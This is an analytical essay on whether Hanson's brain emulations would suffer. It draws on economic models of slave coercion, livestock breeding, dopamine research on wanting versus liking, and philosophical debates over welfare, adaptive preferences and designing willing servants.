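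### Who gets hurt, and how often

*Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe, 1990) uses a model to explain why employers hurt some workers and pay others. To make people work hard, an employer has to treat them better after a good result than after a bad one. The employer also has to offer workers at least as much as they could get elsewhere.

Suppose that hard work leads to good and bad results equally often, and that a worker will only work hard if treated 20 points better after a good result than after a bad one. A worker whose best alternative is worth 30 points might get 40 points of pay after a good result and 20 after a bad one. A worker whose best alternative is worth −10 might get nothing after a good result and 20 points of pain after a bad one, so the second employer pays no wages. Chwe concludes that employers inflict pain on people with bad alternatives, and uses this to explain why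 factory owners during the industrial revolution beat children but not adults. An article on Good Authority similarly describes violence as a way to motivate people who have very bad options or are easy to control.

Employers can also make workers' alternatives worse, for example by hiring guards or confiscating documents. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, add this possibility and find that coercion raises effort but always lowers total welfare. In their model, more productive employers coerce more because they gain more from the extra effort. A coerced worker is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, whereas a free worker usually benefits from one. If this held for ems, misery would be greatest where output was highest, the opposite of what Hanson expects.

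Whether his prediction holds therefore depends a good deal on an em's alternatives. If an em could always retire to a slow speed, an employer would have to offer it something better than that, and making it suffer would seldom be profitable. If its only alternative were deletion, and it dreaded deletion, it would work even if the employer offered almost nothing.

The best punishment also depends on how well the employer can tell whether somebody tried. Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, models this for Roman masters. Let e be the unpleasantness of a day's hard work and q the chance that the master judges the slave's effort correctly. He punishes a slacker with probability q and a hard worker, by mistake, with probability 1 − q. Working hard therefore lowers the chance of punishment by 2q − 1, and the smallest punishment that makes it worthwhile is

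s = e/(2q − 1)

A reward has to be as large as a punishment, but the master gives rewards on most days and punishes a hard worker only by mistake. The following numbers assume that a day's hard work makes the slave 10 points worse off.

| Share of days judged correctly | Size of punishment or reward needed | Average pain per day for a hard worker under threats | Average reward per day for a hard worker under rewards |
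|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 75% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| 99% | 10.2 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

A master who judges badly has to punish savagely and often punishes people who did nothing wrong. This damages slaves he has paid for, so he may do better with rewards. In the first row, rewards are cheaper if a point of punishment costs him more than 1.5 times as much as a point of reward. In the last row, the threshold is 99 times.

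These results favour Caplan. An employer who could log every second of an em's work would be near the bottom of the table, at least in simple jobs. Punishment would also do the employer little damage, because a saved copy could replace a broken em more easily than any human worker has ever been replaced. According to a passage posted by Blattman (2014), historians have generally found that working slaves to death was often profitable when profits were high and owners could easily replace the dead.

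Better monitoring would also reduce what well-treated ems gain from working. In the first row, a worker under rewards receives 30 points on average for work that takes 10 points of effort. In the last row, the worker receives 10.1 points for the same work, a net gain of only 0.1.

The small amount of pain in the last row is misleading, because the slave works hard every day only to avoid it. Eric Hilt makes this point about real slavery in The Economic Historian's *Slavery, Power, and Cliometrics* (2020). Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman had argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that owners used the whip sparingly, citing a Louisiana planter's diary that recorded about 0.7 whippings per field hand per year. Herbert Gutman replied that the same diary showed a whipping every four or five days, often enough for everyone on the plantation to live with the threat. Hilt thinks counting whippings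 was the wrong approach, because people can be terrified of a punishment they never receive.

Copying would make it even easier to spread fear without inflicting much pain. One reader of *The Future of Slavery* suggested that an owner could raise a single em under harsh punishment, copy it, and only pretend to be ready to punish the copies. The copies would all remember the original's punishment.

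### Gangs and cotton

Fogel and Engerman's main claim was that slavery was efficient. They calculated that slave farms in the South produced 28% more than free southern farms from the same land, labour and capital. They attributed the difference to gang labour, in which planters divided the work into simple tasks. The National Humanities Center describes field hands in these gangs working in lockstep under an overseer or driver who carried a whip. Fogel estimated in 1989 that slaves in gangs did as much in 35 minutes as free farmers did in an hour.

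Gang labour largely disappeared after emancipation because free people would not work that way. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated in 1977 that the freed population supplied 28% to 37% less labour per person than it had under slavery. Yoram Barzel's *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (1977) suggests that free workers supply less because they pace themselves, partly to enjoy their leisure and perhaps the working day itself. An owner who keeps the proceeds has no reason to preserve that enjoyment unless it affects output.

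Critics dispute how much of the advantage came from the gangs. The economist Gavin Wright argued that 1860, the year of Fogel and Engerman's data, had an exceptional cotton crop. According to Hilt, critics also stress that owners could move slaves to places where nobody was available for hire, and could send everyone into the fields at harvest time. This second explanation would matter much less for ems, because an employer could get a thousand extra workers for the busy season by copying one willing worker.

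According to an article on Econlib, decades of research have firmly established that slavery was profitable for the average owner. But this doesn't show that slaves worked faster than free people, because owners also gained by not paying wages.

Cotton picking looks like a direct test of whether pain raises output, because overseers weighed each person's cotton daily. In a passage reprinted in Civil War Memory's *What Historians Missed about the Baptist Kerfuffle* (2014), the historian Edward Baptist writes that enslavers used measurement "to calibrate torture", forcing pickers to find faster ways to work. He considers this the ultimate cause of the enormous growth in cotton production.

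The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode had already studied these records. In 2008 they reported, from the books of 142 plantations, that the amount a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attributed most of the increase to new cotton varieties whose bolls were easier to pick. Growers of Sea Island cotton also used whips, but picking rates rose far less for this crop, a different species that did not benefit from the new varieties. According to a 2017 article in Financial History, economic historians have rejected many of Baptist's claims as unsupported.

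Olmstead and Rhode's explanation of the growth is more convincing. But planters used whips throughout the period, so whipping could have raised output in both 1801 and 1862 without causing any of the increase between them. Hilt agrees that the threat of whipping probably made people pick faster. The history suggests that employers can get more output from simple, easily measured work by making workers suffer, as Hanson concedes.

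### Camps, bombs and rewards

The Soviet labour camps are weaker evidence that terror makes workers productive. By one common estimate, Gulag prisoners produced about half to 60% as much as free workers in similar jobs. They were hungry, cold and often ill, and many had no training for the work, so the difference does not measure the effect of fear alone. Prisoners and foremen also falsified their output on a large scale, as we would expect from Hanson's argument about monitoring.

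Caplan is only partly right that the camps did not aim at output. Camp directors had production plans to meet, and they asked for better ways to motivate prisoners. Leonid Borodkin and Simon Ertz described in 2005 how the authorities tied food to output, offered early release for good work, withdrew that offer in 1939, and later restored it at many sites. By 1950 the authorities were paying wages throughout the camp system, having found that they needed rewards even though they could starve or shoot prisoners.

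The nuclear project is better evidence for Caplan, because its scientists did complex work under a real threat. The historian David Holloway recounts a story that Stalin's police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, based the honours for the first test in 1949 on the punishments he had planned for failure. Those who would have been shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those who would have gone to prison got lesser medals. The story may be embellished, but nobody in the project doubted that Beria could have them imprisoned or shot.

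We can't conclude that fear built the Soviet bomb, because the leading scientists also received money, cars and country houses, many of them believed their country needed the weapon, and spies had given them the American design. The Americans had built theirs first, in about three years, with scientists who were free to resign, as at least one did. People can therefore do this kind of work very quickly without terror. The comparison doesn't show that terror slowed the Soviet scientists, since they also had to work in a country ruined by war.

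Roman owners had almost unlimited power over their slaves and still paid many of them. Dari-Mattiacci reports that masters mostly used physical punishment for simple tasks and rewards for work that needed thought and initiative. A slave who ran a business for his master could build up funds, buy his freedom and occasionally become richer than a senator. Some free men sold themselves into slavery to get such posts. Temin (2001) argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* that Roman owners freed slaves so often that slaves had good reason to cooperate. Owners in the American South also rewarded slaves in skilled trades. The historian Charles Dew found that slaves at Buffalo Forge, a Virginia ironworks, earned cash or goods for everything they made beyond a fixed quota.

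These rewards are good evidence for Hanson's view, because owners who could have whipped their slaves chose to pay them instead. They are weaker evidence that the slaves were content, because Buffalo Forge's ironworkers knew that their owner could sell them or their children, and Roman masters continued to beat skilled slaves as well as pay them. In Dari-Mattiacci's model, masters pay skilled slaves because they cannot observe them well, so better surveillance could lead masters to use the whip again.

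Owning workers may also bring little profit when labour is cheap. Fenoaltea notes that there is no point in owning a worker who produces only enough to live on, since a slave also has to be fed. At a subsistence wage, the bookkeeper who costs $240 a day to run would cost an owner $240 whether it was enslaved or free. At a wage 10% above subsistence, enslaving it would save $24 a day, before the cost of guarding it. A bookkeeper hired at that wage has to produce at least $264 worth of work a day, so if resentment lowered its output by a tenth, the owner would lose at least $26.40 a day, more than he saved.

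However, the same thin margins would make terror hard to resist in any job where it raised output by even a few per cent. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Caplan thinks competition favours docile slaves unless strong moral feelings hold it back, while Hanson himself denies that such workers would win. Neither man could cite a direct comparison of terror and good treatment among skilled workers who were unable to leave, and such a comparison would be hard to run ethically.

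### What breeding for output did to animals

Farm animals are the clearest real case of selection for output over many generations. In 1998 Wendy Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications on the side effects of this selection in chickens raised for meat, pigs and dairy cattle. They concluded that animals bred for high production are more at risk of behavioural, physiological and immune problems. In their explanation, an animal has limited resources, and breeding directs more of them to growth or milk, leaving less for fighting disease or coping with stress. The disorders are correlated responses, like the changes in shape that shrimp breeders get when they select for weight.

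Broilers have changed the most. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised strains of chicken from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the birds weighed on average 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Their leg strength has not kept pace with their weight. Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed 51,000 broilers on British farms in a 2008 study and found that about 28% walked badly and 3% could hardly walk.

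In 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues found evidence that bad walking hurts birds. They offered birds a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and they ate more of it the lamer they were.

The parents of these birds have the same enormous appetite but must live much longer, and they would become too fat to breed well if they ate as much as they wanted. Farmers therefore feed them far less than they would choose to eat, and the birds show signs of persistent hunger. Breeders have kept the appetite because it is valuable in the offspring, even though the parents can never satisfy it. An em selected for ambition could be in a similar position if its job gave it no way to advance.

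American dairy cows gave about 2,400 kilograms of milk a year in 1950 and nearly 11,000 by the early 2020s, because of breeding as well as better feeding and care. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2009 that long-term selection for high yield was the main cause of poor welfare in dairy cows. In Norway, Bjørg Heringstad and colleagues tested the effect of selection more directly by comparing cows bred for milk protein with cows bred for resistance to mastitis, a painful udder infection. After five generations, the two groups' mastitis rates differed by about 10 percentage points.

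Breeders have since changed their goals. Norway began to include health and fertility in its breeding programme in the 1970s. The United States added udder health and length of productive life to its main index for dairy bulls in 1994, and fertility in 2003. Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that genetic testing had sped up improvement in these traits. Danish pig breeders had selected sows for the number of piglets born, but many of the extra piglets died. In 2004 they switched to counting piglets still alive on day five, and survival improved.

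Chicken breeders have also made some progress. Dinah Kapell and colleagues reported in 2012 that leg disorders had become less common over 25 years in one company's breeding lines, even though the company was also selecting for growth. Many European retailers have moved to slower-growing breeds. Annie Rayner and colleagues found in 2020 that these breeds were healthier and more active than conventional ones.

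Most of these reforms had a commercial motive. A cow with mastitis gives less milk, an infertile cow has to be replaced, and a dead piglet can't be sold. Broiler parents have gone hungry for longer because relieving their hunger would cost money. Switching to slower-growing breeds also costs money, and it took pressure from shoppers and campaigners. Owners of ems would probably also select against the kinds of suffering that reduced output and tolerate the rest until somebody objected.

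### Selecting the cage instead of the hen

Breeders can sometimes both reduce suffering and raise output by changing what they select. Laying hens in shared cages peck one another, often to death. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment with hens whose beaks he left untrimmed. He caged hens from the same family together and chose which families to breed according to how each cage performed, whereas breeders normally chose the individual hens with the best records.

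Muir published the results in 1996. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 9% in the third. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year. Yearly egg production per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237, because the hens both lived longer and laid more often while alive. By the fourth generation, the hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone.

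The unit of selection mattered because a hen's behaviour affects the output of her neighbours. Suppose a bully in a cage of nine lays 10 extra eggs by driving the others away from the food, and each of her eight neighbours lays 5 fewer. She has the best record in the cage, so a breeder who chooses individuals will breed from her. But the cage as a whole has lost 30 eggs, so a breeder who chooses cages will reject it. Geneticists express this by giving each animal two values, its direct effect on its own output (D) and its average effect on each companion (S). In a group of n animals, its total contribution is

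D + (n − 1)S

Selection among individuals mostly raises D, even if S falls. For the bully, D is 10 and S is −5, which makes her total 10 − 40, or −30. Keeping families together helped Muir because relatives share genes. Cages of bullies did much worse than cages of peaceful hens, so comparing cages revealed a tendency that individual records would have hidden.

An employer of ems could select individuals or whole teams. If it copied the lawyers who brought in the most fees, it might spread a talent for taking the best clients and withholding help. If it copied the teams with the best joint results, it would favour people who made their colleagues more productive, and the office would probably be more pleasant to work in. Hanson argues that sullen or depressed workers harm the mood of those around them, which leads to the same prediction. Employers would have a selfish reason to select teams,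 since they care about the firm's total output, as Muir cared about the cage's.

Selecting by group removes only the suffering that lowers the group's output. Muir's hens stopped killing one another, but they still lived in cages. Ida Thøfner and colleagues reported in 2021 that roughly half to nearly all the laying hens in each Danish flock they examined had fractures of the keel, or breastbone. A hen with a broken keel can go on laying. Similarly, if every member of a legal team worked well while tense, choosing the best team would leave all of them tense.

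### How far workers resemble livestock

A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias asked how ems would differ from border collies, drug-sniffing dogs and racehorses, apart from their mechanics. Working dogs are in some ways a better comparison than broilers, because breeders select them for what they are eager to do. A collie seems to enjoy herding, and an owner could hardly force it to herd well. But collies often become restless and destructive in homes where they have nothing to do, so eagerness for work can make an animal miserable when it has no work.

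Ems would not have the main cause of the problems seen in broilers and cows. An em has no growing body that could use up the resources needed to resist infection, and a more productive brain presumably needs no more resources to run than a mediocre one. The nearest equivalent would be employers shifting ems' time from rest and friendship to work.

Breeding also produces animals unlike any that lived before. Breeders crossed the best birds in each generation and created chickens that weigh more than four times as much as their ancestors did at the same age. Copying creates no new combinations of traits, so every em would begin as a copy of someone who had already lived, and probably functioned well, as a human. Selection among existing people is therefore less likely to produce anything as damaged as a lame broiler. But a long series of tweaks could, if employers kept each one that raised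 output and ignored its side effects.

An animal's mind matters much less to a farmer than an em's mind would to its employer. A broiler chicken can grow while in pain, and the farmer measures only its weight. An em's output consists of its decisions, so distress would often affect its work, which gives the employer some reason to prevent it. An anxious lawyer who checks everything three times is an exception, because the anxiety causes the careful work.

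Unlike a cow, an em could also say what was wrong. Farmers took decades to recognise some side effects of breeding, and scientists had to offer chickens feed containing a painkiller to learn that lameness hurts. An em could complain on the first day, refuse the job, warn other workers or damage the firm. But these actions protect it only if somebody lets it refuse, or if it can at least resist without the owner detecting it. Caplan notes that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who specialised in making them submit. An em's owner could avoid that expense by deleting the copy that complained and making more copies of one that had not.

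## Whether wanting to live and work shows that a life goes well

If employers delete the copies that complain and multiply the ones that don't, nearly every em will eventually say it is glad to be alive. Hanson predicted something similar in Extropy in 1994, writing that most uploads (his word then for emulations) would soon value life "even when life is hard or short".

He describes an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to copy herself. She doesn't care whether the world holds more people like her, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on what it could earn. Most lawyers would refuse once pay got low enough, so the profession would fill with copies of the few who still accepted.

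Hanson expected investors to speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Somebody might also try to change an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restarting from the same saved copy until something worked. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that human values vary enough to make it unnecessary. Attitudes to death would change too. Many people would refuse to make a copy that would probably go broke and lose its hardware, but others would consider this no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. People with the second attitude could take more gambles, so they would multiply.

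Hanson concluded that growing poorer would not be bad from the uploads' own point of view, because their choices showed that they preferred many poor copies to a single rich one. But the original chooses a life that the copy will have to live. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that the easiest people to recruit would be egoists who don't identify with their copies and so don't care what happens to them. The copy will also be an egoist and will care a great deal about its own life, but the original's consent is no evidence that this life will be good.

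### Armstrong's objection and Hanson's reply

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, attacked the scenario in a 2012 post called "Malthusian copying: mass death of unhappy life-loving uploads". He argued that competition would favour uploads that want to live and will work for an income that covers their costs only on average. Suppose the bookkeeper who costs $240 a day to run has no savings, and earns $250 on half of all days and $230 on the rest. After one day, half of all such bookkeepers would be unable to pay for their hardware, although all of them wanted to go on living. Many could survive by running more slowly if the hardware's owner allowed it, but Armstrong is right that a strong wish to live does not prevent this kind of death.

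Hanson replied that any competitive world contains a lot of death if we define death broadly, and that how much terror individuals feel depends on their psychology and how they think about death. He added that Armstrong seemed to believe that the typical animal and the typical human in history had lives not worth living.

Armstrong answered that he would prefer those lives to have been better rather than more numerous. He said he would gladly accept a future without mathematicians, without men or without any copy of himself if that avoided the Malthusian one. This answers only part of Hanson's charge. A person can think that medieval peasants had lives worth living and still prefer fewer, better lives. But about half of all children once died before growing up, and nearly everyone was poor, so if poverty and the risk of an early death are enough to make an upload's life bad, they made most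 past lives bad too.

When a reader pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life now, he replied that it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and said, "That sounds good to me." Armstrong had already disputed that the ems' lives would be worth living, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

One reader asked why Hanson assumed that Armstrong found his own life worth living. A 56-year-old translator suggested that Hanson inferred this from Armstrong still being alive, but doubted that this was enough. The translator could not tell whether the good in their own 56 years had outweighed the bad, and would have asked anyone who proposed creating a second person to live the same life, "Why on earth would you want to do that?" Yet the translator did not want to die, because they had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward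 to, and expected death to be nasty. Another reader knew several people who considered their lives not worth living but stayed alive to make the world better.

A commenter on Econlib argued that people's preference for life over death does not show that life is better than never having been born, because only people who already exist can fear dying. An employer who starts another copy is in the same position as a parent, so the copy's later reluctance to be deleted can't justify creating it.

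Staying alive can also be sensible for someone who expects life to go badly. *The Option Value of Life* explains that a person who can choose to die later keeps the chance of an improvement while limiting the harm if none comes. Suppose an em thinks its new job has a 10% chance of being worth 100 points and a 90% chance of being worth −20. Committing to the job has an expected value of 10 − 18, or −8. If a bad job would become obvious after one day, and the em could then quit having lost only 2 points, trying the job has an expected value of 10 − 1.8, or 8.2. A stored copy that isn't running keeps its chances open without living through any bad days. An em's choice to run is therefore better evidence that its life goes well if it could have chosen storage than if its only alternative was deletion.

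### How much the wish to live proves

In another discussion of Hanson's scenario, a reader suggested that wanting to live is evidence, though imperfect, of a life worth living. A sceptic asked what evidence of a life not worth living would look like, since ems that want copies will spread however miserable they are.

An invented example helps answer the sceptic. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidates would have good lives as ems and 50 would have bad ones, and that 48 of the first group and 30 of the second would want to go on living. Learning that a candidate wants to go on raises the chance that its life is good from 50% to 62%, while learning that it wants to stop lowers the chance to 9%. Wanting to stop is therefore much stronger evidence of a bad life than wanting to go on is of a good one.

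Selection removes the unwilling candidates, whose answers were the stronger evidence. Once employers have copied only the 78 willing candidates, every em wants to live, so we learn nothing new when one says so. If employers copy all 78 equally often, the share of good lives stays at 62%. If a tweak then makes the other 22 want to live without improving their lives, and employers copy them just as often, the share falls back to 50%.

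The reader who defended the wish to live thought that wanting more copies of oneself, or wanting to run faster, would be better evidence that a life goes well. Competition favours those wishes even more directly, so they have the same weakness.

### Wanting without liking

Hanson expects ems to enjoy their lives, not only to want to stay alive. In a passage from his post "Poor Folks Do Smile", quoted in *how safe are uploads*, he argues that pleasure and pain motivated our ancestors in a world near subsistence, and that our descendants will likewise adapt "to find joy and meaning in their near subsistence lives". This assumes that selecting for motivation also selects for enjoyment, which experiments on rats give some reason to doubt.

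In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues believed it too, until their experiments on rats changed their minds. Rats, much like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge how much a rat likes a taste even if it won't eat on its own. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine would starve in front of food, yet they still licked their lips at sugar. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews experiments that raised dopamine instead. The extra dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, but did not reliably change their liking reactions.

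Berridge therefore distinguishes "wanting", the pull that a reward exerts, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. The distinction helps explain addiction. Drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine were pleasure, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, addicts should then enjoy each dose more and get by on less of the drug, but nobody thinks that describes addiction.

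Rats can even come to want something painful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used laser light to stimulate neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation. Rats that received the light with sugar pursued only sugar, and rats that received it with cocaine pursued only cocaine. Rats that received it near an electrified rod shocked themselves repeatedly.

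Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with the rod to find out which neurons were responsible. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Untreated rats touched the rod about three times on the first day and less than once on the third. In other rats, the laser stimulated either all types of neuron in the area or only those with one type of dopamine receptor. Both of these groups took about 14 shocks a day. When the researchers put up a barrier, these rats climbed over it and touched the rod 10 to 12 times in twenty minutes. Their contacts fell by about four-fifths on a day without the laser and rose again when the laser returned.

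About 40% of these rats never worked to switch on the laser by itself, yet they touched the rod almost as often as the others, which suggests that the rats didn't accept the shocks just because the laser felt good. It is harder to rule out that the laser made the shocks less frightening or less painful. On the first day, the stimulated rats spent only a tenth as long as untreated rats kicking bedding at the rod, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat. The study measured how strongly the rats were drawn to the rod, but not how much it hurt them.

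Edmund Rolls disagrees with Berridge about how separate wanting and liking are. He argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that genes specify certain rewards as goals, which makes an animal both work for those rewards and feel something on getting them. Evolution would then need only one mechanism for both. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* takes the middle position that wanting and liking normally rise and fall together but can separate, most clearly in addiction.

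Hard work is therefore fair evidence of enjoyment in a newly scanned em, because its brain links wanting and liking as the original person's did. Each tweak to the em's brain weakens that evidence. Even a small tweak could separate wanting from liking, since drugs that act on dopamine can change wanting without changing liking. An employer who tried a thousand tweaks and kept those that raised output would probably find some that had this effect.

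People without any tweaks also choose things they expect to make them less happy. In a 2015 Econlib post, Caplan quotes Hanson as writing that "we know of many systematic differences between our wants and our happiness". In the surveys Hanson had in mind, people said they would choose more money over more sleep, a shorter commute or time with friends, even though they expected to be less happy as a result. Employers would copy ambitious people, who presumably make such choices more often than most.

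### What a cheerful report is worth

Ems' reports of how they feel may be unreliable, because employers have reasons to reward cheerful answers. Customers prefer a cheerful lawyer, and a copy that says it is miserable may be about to slack or cause trouble. An employer who starts each day's spurs from whichever saved copy sounded happiest will select for real happiness, but also for politeness, optimism and skill at hiding distress. Some of these workers would be sincere but mistaken. Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, takes seriously the possibility that people judge their own lives unreliably, and concludes that many of us may be badly placed to decide whether to create new people. An original has the same problem when deciding whether to be copied.

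Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe an invented emulation called Emma, which a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants her to be safe and useful, so it tests her, erases her memories and alters her mind until she behaves as it wishes. If asked about her job, she would heartily say how happy she is to be filing taxes. Bradley and Saad observe that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is not the same as preventing suffering. They present Emma as an illustration, not a forecast. Hanson's ems would start as particular people with coherent minds, so they would need far less reshaping, but their employers would have the same incentive.

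Caplan and Hanson have both accepted that social pressure distorts what people say about happiness. In the Econlib exchange, Caplan argued that it distorts what people say about their choices even more, because others care more about whether we do the right thing than whether we feel the right way. Hanson commented that this sounded right. An em's statement that it would choose this life again may therefore be less reliable than its statement that it had a good day.

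Better evidence would have to come from a source that selection had not shaped. An inspector could take an early copy of the original, made before any tweaks, put it through the same week of work and ask it how the week felt. The inspector could then delete its answers from the employer's records so that they did not affect who got copied. This would be a good test of the working conditions, but it would reveal less about the current workers, who might by then enjoy things that the early copy hated.

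Researchers could also record the original person's brain activity during a massage, a toothache and a dull meeting, then search the working copies for the same patterns. The patterns should carry over to a faithful copy. They would have to be signs of liking, since a compulsive worker would also show strong signs of wanting. Bradley and Saad warn that an emulation under training may enter states so far outside the human range that nobody would know how to interpret them. This worry grows with the number of tweaks.

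Ems can also take a test that humans can't. Suppose that halfway through the afternoon, an inspector offers to pause Ines while another copy finishes the file just as well, then wake her when it's done. She should accept if she wants the result but dislikes the work, and refuse if she enjoys the work. But a compulsive worker might also refuse, just as the rats kept returning to the rod, so her refusal would be convincing evidence of enjoyment only if the patterns in her brain also looked like pleasure.

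### Whether contentment would be enough

Suppose every one of these tests shows that a copy of Ines is content. She works 12 hours a day, seldom sees a friend and wants nothing else. Philosophers disagree about whether her life is going well for her.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The three theories give the following verdicts on different copies of Ines:

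| Copy | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys her work and wants nothing else | Good | Good | Mixed: achievement and skill, but little friendship or freedom |
| Is tense most of the day, but wants to win cases and wins them | Bad if the strain outweighs the pleasure | Good | Mixed, for the same reasons |
| Enjoys nothing and wants only to go on working | Not good | Good, on the simplest version | Poor |

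Only the simplest desire theory implies that life goes well for the copy that enjoys nothing, and her case is difficult for the theory's defenders. Derek Parfit gave a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Somebody offers to make your life better by addicting you to a drug that gives no pleasure. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for it, and you will always have a supply. This would satisfy thousands of strong desires, yet hardly anyone would welcome it. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's life as a whole, and most people would not want an addict's life. But an em selected to value life under any conditions might want exactly the life she has, so this restriction may not solve the problem in her case. Other desire theorists count only what a person would want if fully informed. We would then need to know whether that person is the tweaked Ines or the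 original.

Hedonism avoids this difficulty, but it counts pleasure as good even when it comes from a false belief. Bradley and Saad's Emma, for example, does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. If the belief puts her in a good mood, a hedonist has to count her morning as good even if she never had a vacation. Robert Nozick made the best-known objection to this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, and argued that most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we also want to do things, not merely feel as if we had done them.

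Objective-list theorists can say what is missing from the contented copy's life, but they have to defend the list. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions depend on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. Hanson has a similar worry. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject the em era to parents who disown a child, and asks them first to study what ems would enjoy and take pride in. He notes that farmers' lives once disgusted foragers, and factory workers' lives disgusted farmers. His advice is good, but a list of human goods should fit ems better than it fits most other digital minds, because an em emulates a human brain and remembers having friends.

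### Wants that shrink to fit

A person who is content with little may have given up wanting more. Philosophers call preferences that change in this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster named the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that the fox's loss of appetite is no reason to give the grapes to someone else. He distinguished adaptive preferences from those that change through learning or through deliberately training oneself to want less. One sign of an adaptive preference is that the old desire returns when its object becomes available. Somebody who has really learned to prefer country life will not move back to the city as soon as it becomes affordable.

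Amartya Sen doubted what deprived people say about their own lives for a similar reason. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen concluded that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life.

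Martha Nussbaum developed this into a list of ten central capabilities, which includes play and some control over one's surroundings. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years. Only men there could move up to better-paid work. Jayamma did not complain or think herself wronged, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum thinks this arrangement was unjust whatever Jayamma felt. Critics such as Serene Khader reply that people in Jayamma's position often know what they are missing and are making the best of bad options, so outsiders should be slow to call their preferences defective.

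Selection changes which people exist, whereas adaptation, the target of Elster's argument, changes what a person wants. If employers find someone who has always loved tax law and never cared for holidays, and copy her a billion times, nobody's desires have shrunk. She formed them as a free, well-paid human with plenty of options. Elster's complaint would apply to a copy that lost interest in holidays after ten years without one, or to one whose employer removed the interest with a tweak. Sen's and Nussbaum's complaint applies to all the copies, because none of them could take a holiday if she wanted to.

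Hanson's own view of human nature gives some reason for caution about what ems would accept. In *Ems Like Alters?* he argues that morality is flexible under competitive pressure. The piece includes a list of things ordinary people have accepted when their culture supported them, such as mass slavery and the starvation of the poor. He uses this to predict that ems will accept short-lived copies. But the same history also shows that people can accept an arrangement that is very bad for them or for others.

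### Willing servants

Even if a contented worker's life goes well, it may be wrong to create her to work. Steve Petersen imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to any specification, and argues that it is permissible to order one who wants above all to serve us. Such a person gets to do what they most want. They did not choose that desire, but none of us chose the desires that evolution and our parents gave us. The machine also took nothing away from them, since they never existed with other desires.

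Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want to dive into the Sun. It knows that its makers gave it this desire, joyfully endorses the desire, and will feel intense pleasure as it sends back its last measurements and is destroyed. They argue that if Sun Probe's life is worth as much as a human's and the mission is trivial, its willingness to sacrifice itself shows a lack of self-respect, and its makers have wronged it. In their view, designers should give such minds a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to examine and change their values. Adam Bales argued in 2025 that designing beings with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Their gladness to serve does not remove the objection, because the designers instilled it for their own ends.

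Petersen's strongest point is that human parents also shape their children's desires. But parents usually hope that a child will develop interests of its own, whereas an employer who wants a reliable worker hopes that the worker will not.

Bradley and Saad doubt that Petersen's defence could cover emulations. Nobody could make Emma endorse her work from the start, because her makers have to reshape her values through long training. Her makers could ask for her consent, but she could not have consented to the training that led her to give it. She also could not be properly informed, because her safety tests depend on deceiving her. Pleasure for later copies would not make up for harm to earlier ones, because the copies who benefit are not the ones who were harmed.

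This objection only partly applies to Hanson's ems, because the original Ines is a free adult who can read about the em economy, take legal advice and refuse. Her copies remember agreeing. But she agrees before anybody knows which tweaks will be profitable, and her copies may have little power to refuse them later. A reader of *Superintelligence 18* expected that an em facing starvation would consent to extensive experiments on its mind in return for little more than a promise not to leave it in abject pain.

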